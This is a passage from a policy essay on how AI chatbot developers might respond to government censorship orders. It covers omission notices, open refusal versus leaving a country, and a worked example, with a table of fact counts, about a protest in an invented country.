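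These notices would meet the second half of the honesty minimum and clear up cases that outsiders can now only guess about. If Thai law was the reason Claude wouldn't criticise the king of Thailand in the Meta Oversight Board's test, for example, the user would have learned that from a notice. A reader in the invented country who learned that the developer had removed casualty figures by official order would at least know to look for them elsewhere.

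A government that can order a model to omit something can also forbid the developer from telling users about the omission. The developer could then keep the service running but have the model openly decline to discuss the protest, so users would lose one answer but wouldn't be misled. A state could prevent such refusals too, by listing questions that a model should answer, as China does. The developer would then have to choose between misleading its users and leaving the country.

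Leaving would hurt the public. In the version of the example where the alternative is a domestic chatbot that gives one fact, most people would get an average of 2.5 facts, down from four in the censored foreign answer. They would also lose the foreign chatbot's help with pensions, illnesses and court forms. The case for leaving depends largely on what other governments would do next. If one government gets silent censorship by threatening to block the service, others will probably make the same threat, and a calculation for a single country omits the effects on their citizens. A developer could reasonably stay if the demand concerned one narrow subject on which the model could remain silent. It should leave if the government insisted that the model assert the ministry's version.

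### The protest again

Suppose, optimistically, that the invented country's media regulator has real independence from the interior ministry. The regulator, the developer and a foreign donor all look at the original answer, with its six facts out of ten, and each one's decision depends on the baseline it uses.

| | Neutral reference (6 against 10) | English answer (6 against 8) | Displaced sources (6 against 3.3 or 6.8) |
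|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Restrict the chatbot until it improves | Require the two missing facts in the national language | Leave it available to the public |
| Developer | Delay the launch | Find out where the two facts were lost | Launch, with links to the exile site |
| Donor | Pay investigators to document events | Pay for national-language tests and reporting | Pay for access for television viewers |

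The regulator should leave the chatbot available as long as it meets the honesty minimum, because restricting it would leave the mostly television-watching public with 2.7 fewer facts per person on this subject for as long as the restriction lasted. A deadline of a few months for adding the hospital's count and the video to the national-language answer would be reasonable, since the model already gives both in English. No answer in either language includes the other two facts, and finding a source for them may take much longer.

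Adding the two facts also settles most of the conflict between groups of users. With eight facts, the chatbot would be 4.7 facts ahead of the alternatives for users who mostly watch television. For those who mostly read the exile site, a loss of 0.8 would become a gain of 1.2. People who would have read the exile site would still get one fact fewer than the site offers, which is a good reason to keep the link to it.

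If the donor can fund only chatbot access or the exile site, it should compare how many facts would reach the public under each option. It should not choose the project with the largest gap over displaced sources, because that gap grows when the exile site closes. If the chatbot relies on the exile site for two of its six facts, supporting the site would protect both the site's own readers and every chatbot user, who would otherwise be left with four facts. The donor could replace the income the site loses to chatbots, on condition that the site lets their crawlers read its pages.
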